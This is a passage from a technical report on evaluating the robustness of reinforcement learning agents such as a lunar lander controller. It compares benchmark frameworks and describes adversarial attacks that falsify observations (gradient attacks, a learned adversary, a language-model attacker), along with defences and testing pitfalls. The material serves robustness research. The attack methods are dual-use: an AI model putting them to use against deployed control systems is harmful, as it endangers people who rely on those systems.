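| Metric | `compute(episodes) -> MetricResult` | Turns finished episodes into a score |

The argument `ctx`, short for context, holds the perturbation budget, the step number and a random seed. In outline, one episode runs as follows:

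```
obs, info = env.reset(episode_seed)
while the episode continues:
    ctx    = StepContext(eps, step, seed)
    seen   = attack.apply(obs, policy, ctx)
    seen   = defence.apply(seen, ctx)
    action = policy.act(seen)
    obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
```

The context includes the budget ε, so one attack object can work for every value in a sweep. A new defence needs only one method; the paper's example multiplies the observation by 0.99. Metrics take finished episodes as input, so users can compute a new score from saved episodes without rerunning the agents.

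Because `loss(obs)` takes only an observation, the policy class rather than the attack determines the attacker's objective. Zhang and colleagues' Walker2d results showed that aiming for the action with the lowest estimated value can do far more damage than aiming for the largest change of action. An attack with its own objective can bypass `loss` and use `forward(obs)`. This is easy for DQN, whose network outputs a value for every action, but a PPO policy outputs only action probabilities or a mean action, so the attacker would need another source of values.

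In the sample code on Mohan and colleagues' package page, the person who adds a policy also writes its `loss` method. Someone who enters a defended policy could therefore supply a loss with useless gradients, by mistake or on purpose, which would make every gradient attack fail. The people who run the benchmark should write this method themselves, or let each attack compute its own loss from the network's output.

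A random attack should either create its random generator once per episode or combine the seed with the step number each time it restarts the generator. If `ctx` holds the same seed throughout an episode and the attack restarts its generator from that seed at every step, it draws the same noise each time. The lander then faces a constant error, which a moving average cannot reduce, so the filter looks less effective against random noise than it is.

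### Robust-Gymnasium's dictionary

Robust-Gymnasium, Gu and colleagues' framework, puts the disturbance inside the environment. Its `step` call takes a dictionary containing the agent's action and the disturbance settings. Within a step, an observation disruptor alters the state and reward the agent receives, and the agent then chooses an action. An action disruptor alters that action, and an environment disruptor determines the dynamics under which the altered action takes effect. Users can combine disruptors and run them at every step, once per episode or at other intervals.

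A single call can thus cover channels that RoAd-RL's `Attack` can't reach. But standard learning algorithms call `step(action)` with a bare action, so they need a small adapter that builds the dictionary. Existing action wrappers need one too, since a wrapper that rescales engine commands, for example, takes numbers and can't process a dictionary. The adapter should also hide the disturbance settings from the agent, because an agent that received the size of the coming noise would have information the threat model doesn't allow.

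Gradient attacks fit this design less easily because they need the policy, which the environment doesn't contain. The caller must either pass in the policy with the settings or compute the perturbation outside the environment. Random noise doesn't need the policy, and neither does the adversary that Gu and colleagues built from a large language model, which receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and outputs a false state.

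According to the *Observation Disruptor* page of Robust Gymnasium's documentation, one disruptor handles both the observed state and the observed reward. An evaluator who uses it should therefore record the true reward before the disruptor acts.

### The environment from the adversary's side

A learned adversary is itself a reinforcement learning agent, so it needs an environment to train in. RoAd-RL's `Attack.apply` can run a trained adversary but can't train one, because the call doesn't provide a reward or an end-of-episode signal.

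From the adversary's side, the victim is part of the environment. At each step the adversary observes the true state $s$ and chooses a false one, $\hat s$. The victim then acts on $\hat s$, and the simulation moves to a new state with probability

$$\hat p(s' \mid s, \hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

The adversary's reward is the victim's reward with its sign reversed. As long as the policy $\pi$ stays fixed, this is an ordinary MDP, so any standard algorithm can search for a good attack. A wrapper that presents it looks like this:

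```
class AdversaryEnv:                  # action space: permitted perturbations
    def reset(seed):
        s, info = env.reset(seed)
        victim.reset()
        return s, info

    def step(delta):
        seen   = clip(s + project(delta, eps))
        action = victim.act(seen)
        s, r, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
        return s, -r, terminated, truncated, info
```

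On LunarLander, the adversary's action is a list of up to eight small numbers, while the victim still chooses among four engine commands. When the victim loses 100 points for a crash, the adversary gains 100.

*ADARO-RL*, a library from the French research institute IRT SystemX, provides wrappers that perturb either the observations or the environment, from the perspective of the agent or the adversary. For a learned adversary, the code in IRT SystemX's *Coverage for adaro_rl / pipelines / online_attack.py* (2026) uses the same observation space as the environment and takes the space of perturbations as the adversary's action space. Users can then pass the trained adversary to the agent-side wrapper in the same way as a gradient attack, so both kinds of attack share one evaluation loop.

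The same arrangement works with two players. Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* treats a fixed victim as part of the environment of the attacker that plays against it. Phantom, a library for multi-agent simulations, has an adapter that presents a multi-agent environment as a single-agent one, provided only one agent is learning.

If the victim has memory, as a moving-average filter does, its next action depends partly on information that the true state doesn't contain. The adversary may succeed without this information, but if the threat model grants it white-box knowledge, the wrapper should include the contents of the victim's memory in the adversary's observations. Leaving them out makes the attacker weaker than the threat model describes.

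### Which agent the attack receives

In RoAd-RL's pipeline, the attack acts before the defence. Mohan and colleagues' attack formulas use the gradient of the policy's loss at the raw observation, with no term for the defence, so every gradient attack they describe is oblivious. This threat model is the default because the pipeline passes `policy` to the attack and keeps `defence` in a separate variable.

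The repair is to combine the policy and its defence into one object that has the methods of a policy:

```
class DefendedAgent:
    def reset():
        memory = defence.initial_memory()

    def forward(obs):                       # trial call
        seen, _ = defence.transform(obs, memory)
        return policy.forward(seen)

    def act(obs):                           # real call
        seen, memory = defence.transform(obs, memory)
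        return policy.act(seen)
```

The evaluator passes this combined policy and defence to `attack.apply` in place of the bare policy and leaves RoAd-RL's separate defence slot empty, so the method's signature doesn't have to change. The loss must also be computed through the defence, or the gradients will still be those of the undefended policy. Even with access to the defence, the attack may be weak. Rounding, for example, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so an adaptive attack needs other methods to get past it. To compare oblivious and adaptive attacks, the evaluator can run the same attack once with the bare policy and once with the combined object.

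Keeping the defence separate from the policy lets anyone test it alone and combine it with any attack. Mohan and colleagues deny defences access to the policy's internals for this reason. Their rule excludes some defences, such as one that rejects an observation when two copies of the policy give different outputs for it. Combining the policy and the defence in one object allows such defences, because the attack and the evaluator call only the object's outer methods.

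The evaluation function in IRT SystemX's ADARO-RL computes gradient attacks on a "reference agent", which may or may not be the victim. The option `self_reference` is false by default, so the function builds the reference agent separately, from its own checkpoint. This suits a black-box test in which the attacker trains a substitute. A white-box attack requires setting the option to true, because otherwise the gradients may come from a network with different weights, and the victim may look robust only because the attack didn't transfer. The function also has no separate way to specify an inference-time defence, so a filter has to be built into the agent or added as an environment wrapper.

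### Defences that remember

Several of RoAd-RL's defences store past observations: the moving average keeps three, the median filter five, and the detector a buffer of recent readings. These defences must start each episode with an empty memory. Suppose one episode ends with the lander on the ground at height 0 and the next begins at height 1.4. If the moving average still holds two old readings, it outputs (0 + 0 + 1.4)/3, or about 0.47, and the policy may brake as if the ground were near.

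The published signature for defences has no `reset` method. A defence can clear its memory when the step number in `ctx` returns to its starting value, but this works only if the evaluator restarts the count each episode, so a separate `reset` method is safer. When episodes run in parallel, each needs its own memory, or the filter will average readings from different landers.

Errors caused by trial calls are harder to notice. A ten-step PGD attack evaluates the agent ten times before it returns an observation. If each evaluation goes through a moving average that stores every input, the three stored readings are soon all trial versions of the current observation. The filter then no longer averages over time, so it smooths less and reacts faster than the defence the benchmark is meant to test, and the result could be too high or too low. `DefendedAgent` therefore updates its memory in `act`,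 while `forward` reads the memory without changing it.

A defence must also never receive the true observation. The detector of Mohan and colleagues replaces a suspicious input with "the most recent clean observation". This is realistic if "clean" means the last reading that the detector accepted, but not if it means the last reading before the attack, because a real system would not know which reading that was. True values can also leak through `info`, where a programmer may have stored them for logging, or through Gymnasium's `unwrapped` attribute, which exposes the environment beneath its wrappers. The evaluator should therefore pass a defence only the altered observation and a context that contains no true values.

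### Retrained and recurrent policies, and other channels

A training-time defence produces a different policy, so it doesn't need its own class. The evaluator loads the new policy in place of the original and tests it with the defence slot empty. Each result should carry two labels, one for the policy and one for the inference-time defence, so that a retrained lander with a filter is a separate entry from the same lander without one. The attack has to be recomputed on the retrained network, because replaying perturbations computed for the original policy would be a transfer attack, which is a weaker test.

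A recurrent policy carries a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has observed so far in the episode. `act(obs)` has no argument for the hidden state, so the policy object has to store it. As with a filter's memory, `reset` clears the hidden state, trial calls only read it, and real calls update it. A gradient attack must start from the current hidden state. If `forward` starts from an empty one at every call, the attack computes its gradient as if the episode had just begun, when the policy may respond very differently to the same observation.

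An attack on actions can't use `Attack.apply`, which takes an observation and returns one. Instead, a wrapper changes the policy's action before passing it to `env.step`. The wrapper needs to give the attacker the chosen action and, if the threat model allows it, the true state, so that the attacker can decide when to attack.

Attacks on dynamics need deeper access to the environment because they change the simulator's parameters, such as gravity or the mass of the craft. Gu and colleagues note that not every task in their framework supports every kind of disruption. The wrapper has to restore the normal values at `reset`, or changes from one episode will carry over into the next. If each episode multiplies gravity by 1.1, for example, gravity will have more than doubled after eight episodes.

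This suggests a general interface with three optional methods for an attack: one that changes the environment at the start of an episode, one that changes observations and one that changes actions. An attack that uses only one channel does not override the other two methods. The evaluator can then check from the code that an attack uses only the channels named in the threat model.

### Tests for every new component

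A faulty attack or defence usually produces a plausible number instead of stopping the program, so each one should pass a set of small tests before it enters the benchmark. The most basic test is to set ε to 0 and compare the run with a clean run from the same seed. The actions and rewards must match exactly at every step, because two different runs can have similar average returns. If the run includes a defence, the clean run must include it too, because a filter that multiplies readings by 0.99, for example, can change the agent's behaviour even without an attack.

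A common cause of failure is a random attack that shares a random number generator with the environment. Each draw the attack makes then changes the environment's later random values, such as the wind or the next starting position, even if the attack multiplies its noise by zero. Gymnasium's `reset(seed)` seeds the environment's generator but not the separate one used to sample random actions, so a random policy needs its own seed.

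| Test | Requirement | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Zero budget | ε = 0 reproduces the clean run step by step | Shared random generator; changed number format |
| Bound | The final change to each observation stays within ε in the stated norm and units | Clipping or scaling in the wrong order |
| Known answer | FGSM on a linear function returns $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ | Reversed sign; attack that does nothing |
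| Unaltered original | The environment's observation is the same before and after the attack | Attack that overwrites the array it receives |
| Idle queries | An attack that queries the agent 100 times and returns the true observation leaves the run unchanged | Trial calls that update a filter or hidden state |
| Episode order | Episode 7 gives the same result alone and after episodes 1 to 6 | Memory or altered dynamics that survive `reset` |
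| Constant input | If the attack always sends the same observation, a deterministic agent acts identically in episodes with different true states | Defence that can read the true state |
| Repetition | Two runs with the same seeds agree | Component without a seed |

The zero-budget test isn't enough, as ADARO-RL's code shows. The base class in IRT SystemX's *Coverage for adaro_rl / attacks / base_attack.py* (2026) checks each altered observation for NaN, the value computers use for an undefined number. If it finds one, it issues a warning and returns the clean observation. For the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, the scaling routine divides ε by the length of the perturbation. At ε = 0 this becomes 0/0, which gives NaN, so an attack that uses the routine passes the test only because the check restores the clean observation.

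The same check can cancel a real attack. Under the ℓ0 norm, the attacker may change a set number of features by as much as their range allows. The routine gives every feature an infinite bound, marks the chosen features with 1 or −1 and the rest with 0, and multiplies the marks by the bound. Zero times infinity is NaN, so for observations stored as floating-point numbers, such as LunarLander's, the check discards the whole perturbation. An ℓ0 attack that relies on this version of the routine would never change anything, and every victim would appear perfectly robust to it. The attack would pass the zero-budget and bound tests but fail a known-answer test. IRT SystemX reports 90 per cent test coverage for the file, but coverage measures how much of the code the tests run, not whether its results are correct.

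A zero gradient causes a similar problem under the other norms, because the perturbation then has zero length even when ε isn't zero. The check covers a whole batch of observations, so if several episodes run as one batch, a zero gradient in one of them cancels the attack in all of them for that step. The evaluator should count how often this happens and report the count alongside the return.

The bound test should measure the observation that the agent receives after any scaling and clipping. ADARO-RL can scale a perturbation in proportion to the feature's value, and IRT SystemX's code does this after applying ε. With ε = 0.1, a feature with a value of 3 can therefore change by 0.3. This is valid if the threat model defines the budget as a percentage, but it exceeds a plain ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The full method also clips the altered observation to the environment's limits, whereas the short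 usage example in IRT SystemX's documentation adds the perturbation without clipping.

Components should also reject incompatible settings. A sample command in IRT SystemX's documentation applies FGM_D, a gradient attack for policies with discrete actions, to HalfCheetah, whose actions are continuous. The command also sets the perturbation limit ε to 0.01, while the Python example that the documentation presents as equivalent sets it to 0.1. A check at startup can catch the mismatched attack but not the difference in ε, because both values are valid, so the program should save the value it used with every result.

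## Choosing among the existing frameworks

A published framework may already supply much of the software that a threat model requires. Five frameworks available in 2026 differ mainly in what they disturb. RoAd-RL and ADARO-RL concentrate on false observations. The *RRLS* suite (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) changes the physics of simulated robots. Robust-Gymnasium can disturb observations, rewards, actions and physics. The newest, *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), falsifies the camera images of agents that learn an internal model of their surroundings.

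| | RoAd-RL | ADARO-RL | Robust-Gymnasium | RRLS | ARB4WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | Observations | Observations, environment | Observations, rewards, actions, physics | Physics, actions | Camera images |
| Attacks | FGSM, PGD, a sparse gradient attack | Random noise, single-step gradient attacks, learned adversary | Random noise, altered physics, a language model; users can add others | Grid of physical parameters, trained adversaries | Single-step and multi-step gradient attacks with five objectives |
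| Defences | Seven inference-time filters | Adversarial training | Robust training algorithms, compared in the paper | Four robust training methods | Compression, smoothing, added noise |
| Environments | LunarLander, highway driving, CartPole, BipedalWalker, Atari | HalfCheetah in the examples; users can add others | More than 60 tasks | Six simulated robots | 20 robot control tasks |
| Metrics | Mean and median return, worst episodes, safety violations, AUC-ε | No robustness score listed | Return, plus safety cost in some tasks | Worst and average return over the grid | Area under the return curve, recovery through a defence, loss to adaptive attacks |
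| Algorithms | DQN, PPO, SAC | Discrete and continuous policies, with or without a critic | PPO, SAC and eight specialised algorithms in the paper | TD3 and methods built on it | Four agents of the Dreamer family |
| Latest version or paper | 0.0.2 (first release November 2025) | 0.3.0 (April 2026) | Paper of 2025 | Paper of June 2024 | Paper of June 2026 |

Mohan and colleagues also publish a table comparing RoAd-RL with three libraries for supervised learning and two code collections from research papers. The table leaves out RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium, so a reader could easily conclude that RoAd-RL had no competitors.

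### Three tools for false observations

RoAd-RL is suited to testing inference-time filters on small tasks. Besides FGSM and PGD, it offers the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which ranks features by their influence on the policy's output and changes only the top ones, two per iteration by default. Users can train agents with Stable-Baselines3, a library of standard learning algorithms, or supply their own networks.

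The software and the paper differ somewhat. The page for version 0.0.2 of Mohan and colleagues' package lists a filter based on principal component analysis where the paper has a detector of suspicious readings. The package's outlier filter uses standard deviations, while the paper's uses median absolute deviations. For normally distributed readings, the paper's limit of four median absolute deviations is about 2.7 standard deviations, so copying the paper's 4 into the package would make the filter much looser. The package also has a folder for adversarial training, which the paper still lists as future work. PyPI (2025), the public index of Python packages, dates the first release to 6 November 2025, seven months before the paper. Reports of results from RoAd-RL should therefore give the version and every filter's settings.

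ADARO-RL has a wider choice of attackers. IRT SystemX lists three kinds of random noise and ten gradient attacks. The gradient attacks cover five targets, each with a plain and a sign version: a policy with discrete actions, a policy with continuous actions, a critic that values states, a critic that values actions, and a policy together with its critic. ADARO-RL is therefore convenient for measuring how much an attacker gains from access to the critic. All ten attacks take a single gradient step, so an evaluator who wants PGD has to implement it. The library can train agents under attack, but IRT SystemX lists no inference-time filters. The archive of version 0.3.0 on the package index is only 10 kB, and the installation instructions use the code repository, so the exact repository revision is the safest record of what ran.

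ARB4WM tests Dreamer and its three variants, agents that compress each camera image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and learn to predict how that state changes. They use sequences generated by this learned model to improve their behaviour. Since the latent state carries over from step to step, one false image can distort the agent's estimate of its surroundings for some time. Zhang, Tan and colleagues therefore give the attacker five possible aims: to change the distribution over actions, to change its entropy (how undecided the policy is), to lower the estimated value, to move the latent state, or to disrupt the agreement between predicted and observed latent states. The attacker may alter every frame, half of the sequence or scattered frames. The framework also tests input filters against adaptive attacks. Two or three of the five aims would not apply to a DQN lander, which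 has no learned model of its surroundings.

### Robust-Gymnasium's disrupted MDP

Gu and colleagues describe all their disturbances with one extension of the MDP, the disrupted MDP:

$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{dis}} = (S, A, T, P, r, D_s, D_r, D_a)$$

$T$ is the number of steps in an episode, and the disruptors $D_s$, $D_r$ and $D_a$ are functions that alter the state, the reward and the action. When the agent chooses $a_t$, the environment executes $\tilde a_t = D_a(a_t)$ and moves to state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P_t(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \tilde a_t)$. The dynamics $P$ and the reward function $r$ may also differ from the nominal $P^0$ and $r^0$ that the agent expects. The objective is the expected sum of $r_k(s_k, \tilde a_k)$, the environment's own reward for the actual state and the executed action.

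This formulation is the state-adversarial MDP from the start of the report when only $D_s$ is active, and a robust MDP when only $P$ is altered. An evaluator can therefore keep the task and agent fixed, change the threat, and test whether a method that withstands one threat also withstands another.

The disturbances come in four modes:

- Random disturbance adds Gaussian or uniform noise to any of the channels.
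- In adversarial disturbance, an algorithm chooses the change within a permitted set so as to harm the agent. This also works on any channel, and users can plug in their own algorithm.
- An internal dynamic shift changes the robot's own body, for instance the size of its head or the length of its legs.
- An external disturbance changes the surroundings: wind, friction, the distance to a table, or a second robot arm that gets in the way.

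Robust-Gymnasium's more than 60 tasks come from eleven existing sets. They include 11 standard control tasks, 12 tasks for robot arms, 12 in which several agents share control of one robot and 9 with safety limits, as well as mazes, robot hands and humanoids. The smallest tasks are quick to run, while the humanoid has 151 observations and 51 actions. LunarLander is available with altered states, actions and rewards, but the task list shows no altered physics for it. Robust-Gymnasium uses version 3 of LunarLander and RoAd-RL uses version 2, so anyone comparing their results should first settle on one version.

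Gu and colleagues use an in-training protocol, which applies the disturbance in both training and testing, and a post-training protocol, which applies it only in testing. A lander that trains in noise can learn to react less to each reading, so an in-training score measures how well an algorithm learns under that noise. A post-training score measures how well a trained policy handles a disturbance that was absent from its training, as in a test-time attack.

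However, the labels need checking. For one experiment with noisy rewards, the caption of the post-training plot describes the reverse arrangement, in which PPO was trained with noise and tested without it. Gu and colleagues also define their usual score as performance in the "original (deployment) environment", but under the post-training protocol the original and deployment environments differ.

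### Mostly noise, and one adversary

| Algorithms | Task | Disturbance | How it was chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, SAC | HalfCheetah | Noise on states or actions, standard deviation 0.1 or 0.15 | At random | Returns fell as noise grew, especially after undisturbed training |
| OMPO | Ant, Hopper | Gravity and wind; torso and foot length | At random or on a fixed schedule | Returns fell significantly |
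| RSC, ATLA, DBC | Opening a door, lifting an object | Door distance together with handle height; object position together with colour | By preset patterns | RSC was the most stable |
| PCRPO, CRPO | Walker2d with a safety limit | Noise on actions or on the observed safety cost, standard deviation 0.15 or 0.3 | At random | CRPO declined quickly; PCRPO did better with noise than without |
| MAPPO, IPPO | HalfCheetah controlled by two agents | Noise on states, actions or rewards | At random | Both declined; MAPPO declined less when the noise affected only part of the system |
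| PPO | Ant | False states every 100 or 500 steps | By a language model | Returns fell more than under uniform noise |

Only the last of these experiments has an adversary that responds to what is happening. The disturbance in the HalfCheetah plots is captioned an "adversary attack", but it is Gaussian noise according to the text. Random noise can do far less damage than a well-aimed attack, as the Walker2d results at the start of the report showed. An algorithm that stays stable in the first five rows therefore tolerates noise or altered physics, but it may still fail against an attacker.

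The physical disturbances are quite large. In one version of the Ant task, gravity follows a sine curve between one and two times the Earth's (9.81 to 19.62 m/s²), and wind strength varies between 0.8 and 1.2. The schedule doesn't depend on what the robot does, so the disturbances aren't timed to hit when it is off balance.

In the language-model experiment, the prompt also includes the previous reward, a permitted range for the noise (here 0.2 to 0.8), and an instruction to disturb the state if the reward has risen. An attack every 100 steps alters only ten observations in a 1,000-step episode, but it still reduced returns more than uniform noise from the same range. More frequent attacks reduced returns further.

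This is weaker evidence for language models as attackers than it may appear. The code that Gu and colleagues print uses the model's reply as the new observation without checking that it is within the range, so the model may have had a larger budget than the noise it was compared with. The noise was also an odd baseline because its values, between 0.2 and 0.8, are always positive, which makes it a constant shift of 0.5 plus a random part of at most 0.3. Without a gradient attack or a trained adversary on the same task, nobody can tell how close the language model came to the worst case. Gu and colleagues used three training seeds for single-agent tasks and five for multi-agent ones, and plan to add more.

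### RRLS: the worst case over a grid of altered robots

RRLS limits the question to physics and measures it more systematically. Its six tasks run in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker have to move forward, HumanoidStandup has to get up from the floor, and InvertedPendulum has to balance a pole on a cart.

Each task has two types of uncertainty set, which defines the range of conditions the agent should withstand. One type varies one, two or three physical parameters. For HalfCheetah, the largest set covers ground friction from 0.1 to 4.0 (normally 0.4), torso mass from 0.1 to 7.0 (normally 6.36) and back thigh mass from 0.1 to 3.0 (normally 1.53). These ranges are lopsided, since friction can rise to ten times its normal value but torso mass can rise by only 10 per cent. Some ranges also extend far beyond anything an engineer would expect, such as one that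 lets an Ant leg weigh 75 times as much as usual. The other type lets an adversary apply forces to parts of the body, such as Hopper's foot, with each force component between −3 and 3.

RRLS scores a finished policy by dividing the range of each parameter into equal steps and testing the policy on every combination. Ten values for each of three parameters would give 1,000 slightly different robots. RRLS takes the lowest return as the worst-case score and the mean as the average score. The grid can miss a bad combination between its points, which makes the worst-case score too high. But each return is a noisy average over episodes, and the lowest of many such averages tends to fall below the true minimum. Retesting the worst few combinations with fresh episodes would reduce this second error.

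Zouitine and colleagues compared five training methods on the three-parameter sets of five tasks, leaving out InvertedPendulum:

- TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, trains on the normal robot only. The other four methods build on it.
- Domain randomisation draws new physical parameters at random for each training episode.
- RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning) trains an adversary alongside the agent that disturbs the dynamics, in its original form by applying forces.
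- NR-MDP (noisy action robust MDP) lets an adversary interfere with the agent's actions. If the agent chooses $a$ and the adversary $\bar a$, the robot carries out $\alpha a + (1-\alpha)\bar a$.
- M2TD3 (max-min TD3) learns how the value of an action depends on the physical parameters, and trains an adversary to pick the parameters with the lowest value.

Every method trained for five million steps with each of ten seeds. That comes to 250 runs and 1.25 billion steps, a reminder of how expensive it is to compare training-time defences. To combine the tasks, Zouitine and colleagues rescaled each score $v$:

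$$\frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{|v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}}|}$$

TD3 scores 0 by construction, and M2TD3 scores 1 wherever it beats TD3, which it did on every task.

| Method | Worst case, mean of five tasks | Average case, mean of five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.00 ± 0.60 | 0.00 ± 0.68 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 ± 1.01 | 1.00 ± 0.59 |
| RARL | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.30 ± 0.71 |
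| NR-MDP | −0.58 ± 0.45 | −0.58 ± 0.15 |

The best method depends on whether the score measures worst-case or average performance. M2TD3 scores highest in the worst case and domain randomisation scores highest on average, as their training objectives would suggest. RARL performs better than TD3 in the worst case but worse on average.

The scores vary too much to draw firm conclusions about some of these gaps. On HumanoidStandup, M2TD3 has a worst-case score of 1.0 ± 3.32 and TD3 has 0.0 ± 2.27. The rescaling contributes to this spread because it divides by the gap between M2TD3 and TD3, so a small gap magnifies the noise. On HalfCheetah, domain randomisation slightly beats M2TD3 in the worst case (1.07 against 1.0), but Zouitine and colleagues call the difference statistically insignificant. They suggest that this robot is so stable that it gains little from cautious training.

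The text also contradicts the table at one point. In the table, domain randomisation has better worst-case performance than RARL on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, but worse on Ant and HumanoidStandup. Zouitine and colleagues write that it beats RARL in the worst case except on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker.

RRLS can also run a policy against an adversary that reacts at every step. In this test, RARL scored −74 on HalfCheetah and NR-MDP scored 10,990, but each faced only the adversary it had trained with. Zouitine and colleagues warn that these scores can't be used to rank the two methods, since the adversaries had different powers.

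### Altered physics and altered observations are different claims

Let $J(\pi, p)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in an environment with dynamics $p$. The worst case is $\min_{p} J(\pi, p)$ in RRLS and $\min_{\nu} J(\pi \circ \nu, p^0)$ in an observation benchmark, where $p^0$ is the normal physics and $\nu$ is the adversary that falsifies observations. Accurate readings help the agent notice and correct for altered physics, but an attacker who falsifies observations exploits the agent's trust in its readings.

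A simplified lander shows that improving one kind of robustness can reduce the other. Suppose the craft has tilt $x_t$, and at each step the policy removes a fraction $k$ of the tilt it perceives, with $k$ between 0 and 1. Wind adds $w_t$, and an attacker adds $\delta_t$ to the reading:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k(x_t + \delta_t) + w_t$$

In a steady wind $w$ with true readings, the tilt settles at $w/k$. In still air, one false reading tips an upright craft by $k\delta$. Raising $k$ from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore reduces the tilt in wind from $10w$ to $2w$ but increases the tilt from a single false reading from $0.1\delta$ to $0.5\delta$. Training in wind favours the larger $k$, and so makes the craft more sensitive to a false reading. If the attacker holds the false reading constant, the tilt eventually reaches the size of $\delta$ for any $k$ above zero, so neither setting protects against that attack.

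Both benchmarks tested some defences against threats that those defences were not trained for. ATLA trains an agent against a learned adversary that falsifies its observations. Gu and colleagues found it less stable than RSC in a test that instead changed the position of a door and its handle. NR-MDP, which trains against interference with actions, scored below ordinary TD3 when RRLS changed masses and friction. Other differences between the methods may have contributed to these results, but neither result shows how well the defence works against the threat it was trained for. Zouitine and colleagues put attacks on observations in a separate family because these attacks leave the agent with only partial information about the state.

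Researchers who want to claim robustness to both observation attacks and altered physical parameters have to test both. This needs little extra software, since RRLS follows the Gymnasium interface and an evaluator can wrap any of its tasks in an observation attack. Running the attack first at the normal physical parameters and then at altered ones separates the two effects.

### What general libraries supply

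Libraries for attacks on supervised models are older and much more widely used than those for reinforcement learning. RLAttack was an early attempt at a similar library for reinforcement learning. In the comparison by Mohan and colleagues, RobustBench includes attacks, defences and metrics, Foolbox includes attacks but no defences, and CleverHans includes attacks and a limited set of defences. They rate only Foolbox as supporting reinforcement learning, and only partially, and none of the three connects to Gymnasium or Stable-Baselines3. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) covers a broader range of threats, which KIOS, a research centre in Cyprus, lists as evasion (altering inputs at test time), poisoning, extraction (copying a model) and inference (learning about the model's training data).

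A library built to attack classifiers can still attack a single decision by a reinforcement learning agent. For example, its gradient code can treat a DQN agent for Lunar Lander as a classifier with eight inputs and four classes. The evaluator has to add everything that makes the task sequential: running the loop over steps, keeping the state of filters and recurrent policies between steps, choosing when to attack, and measuring the return instead of the library's own success rate.

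A general library is perhaps most useful for checking an evaluator's own attack code. Given the same network, observation, loss and ε, the evaluator's FGSM and the library's should produce perturbations that agree to within rounding error. A disagreement found this way usually takes minutes to trace, but can take days if it is first noticed as a surprising average return.

### Matching a framework to the question

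RoAd-RL needs the least new code for testing filters on a trained DQN, PPO or SAC agent, provided the evaluator combines each filter with the policy so that the attack can account for it. ADARO-RL, with PGD added, is better suited to comparing attackers with different access, or agents before and after adversarial training. ARB4WM is the natural choice for Dreamer agents that work from images.

For testing whether a robot will still work when it is heavier or the floor is slippery, RRLS has the clearest scoring procedure, as well as published results to compare with. Its ranges should be replaced if the real robot can't plausibly vary that much. Robust-Gymnasium suits questions that involve more than one channel, such as whether a policy that tolerates noisy sensors also tolerates a faulty motor, and it includes multi-agent and safety tasks. Its built-in noise is only a first test, so a claim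 about attackers needs a stronger adversary in the adversarial mode. It can also disturb rewards during training, which allows a simple poisoning experiment but not a test for planted backdoors. All five frameworks assume an agent that learns by acting in a simulator, so agents that learn from a fixed dataset need a different benchmark in which the attacker can corrupt that dataset.

Writing a new evaluator makes sense when the existing frameworks cannot express the threat model. For example, an attacker may be able to falsify only some features, with a separate limit for each and scales frozen from a reference agent. An unusual simulator or a policy with its own kind of memory can also justify a new evaluator. Even then, adding the missing attack or wrapper to an existing framework is usually enough, and keeping that framework's tasks and scoring lets other people rerun the result. A fully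 independent evaluator should reproduce at least one published result, including the clean return, before anyone relies on it for new results.

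## Choosing attacks strong enough to test a defence

A weak attack makes every defence look safer than it is, and it can also change their ranking because it overstates the safety of some more than others. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) report that a defended agent on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, had a return of 4,292 without an attacker, 4,986 with random noise and −1,296 under the strongest of five attacks. The random noise and the strongest attack had the same perturbation budget.

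### Attacks that look one step ahead

Random noise is the weakest attack worth running. It adds a random number between −ε and ε to each feature of the observation at every step. Most of these changes cancel out. If a policy's output depends equally and linearly on $d$ features, the worst perturbation moves that output $\sqrt{3d}$ times as far as a typical random one. The factor is about 5 for LunarLander's eight features and about 145 for a game screen of 84 by 84 pixels. Noise is still useful as a check, because a gradient attack that does no more damage than noise probably has a fault.

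A gradient attack on the action uses FGSM or PGD to make the victim's preferred action less probable. Sun, Zheng and colleagues call this attack MinBest. They use the name MinQ for the version that pushes a DQN agent towards the action with the lowest Q-value.

Maximal action difference (MAD) looks for the false observation that changes the policy's output most. It quantifies the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For a PPO agent, Zhang and colleagues penalise this same quantity in training. The divergence is zero at the true state $s$ and can't be negative, so its gradient at $s$ is also zero, and an attack that starts there never moves. MAD therefore has to start from a random point inside the budget. Without a random start, every victim would look perfectly robust.

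MAD can't tell a harmful change of action from a harmless one, and PPO has no action values that could help. Robust Sarsa, from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, learns those values first. The attacker runs the victim and records each state, action and reward, along with the next state and action. It then fits a network $Q$ that minimises

$$\sum \big(r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum \max_{\hat a \text{ near } a}\big(Q(s,\hat a) - Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

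The first term makes the value of an action agree with the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The victim takes much the same action whenever it is in a given state, so the data contain little about the alternatives. Without the second term, $Q$ could vary wildly between recorded actions and lead the attacker towards actions whose true value isn't low. Once $Q$ is trained, the attacker uses gradient steps at each decision to find the $\hat s$ in $B(s)$ that minimises $Q(s, \pi(\hat s))$. The weight $\lambda$ and other settings affect the result, so *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* trains 30 value functions per victim and reports the strongest attack.

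### Why the best adversary solves an MDP of its own

All these attacks choose each perturbation separately. An attacker that plans ahead could accept a harmless action now to steer the lander into a state where the next false reading causes a crash.

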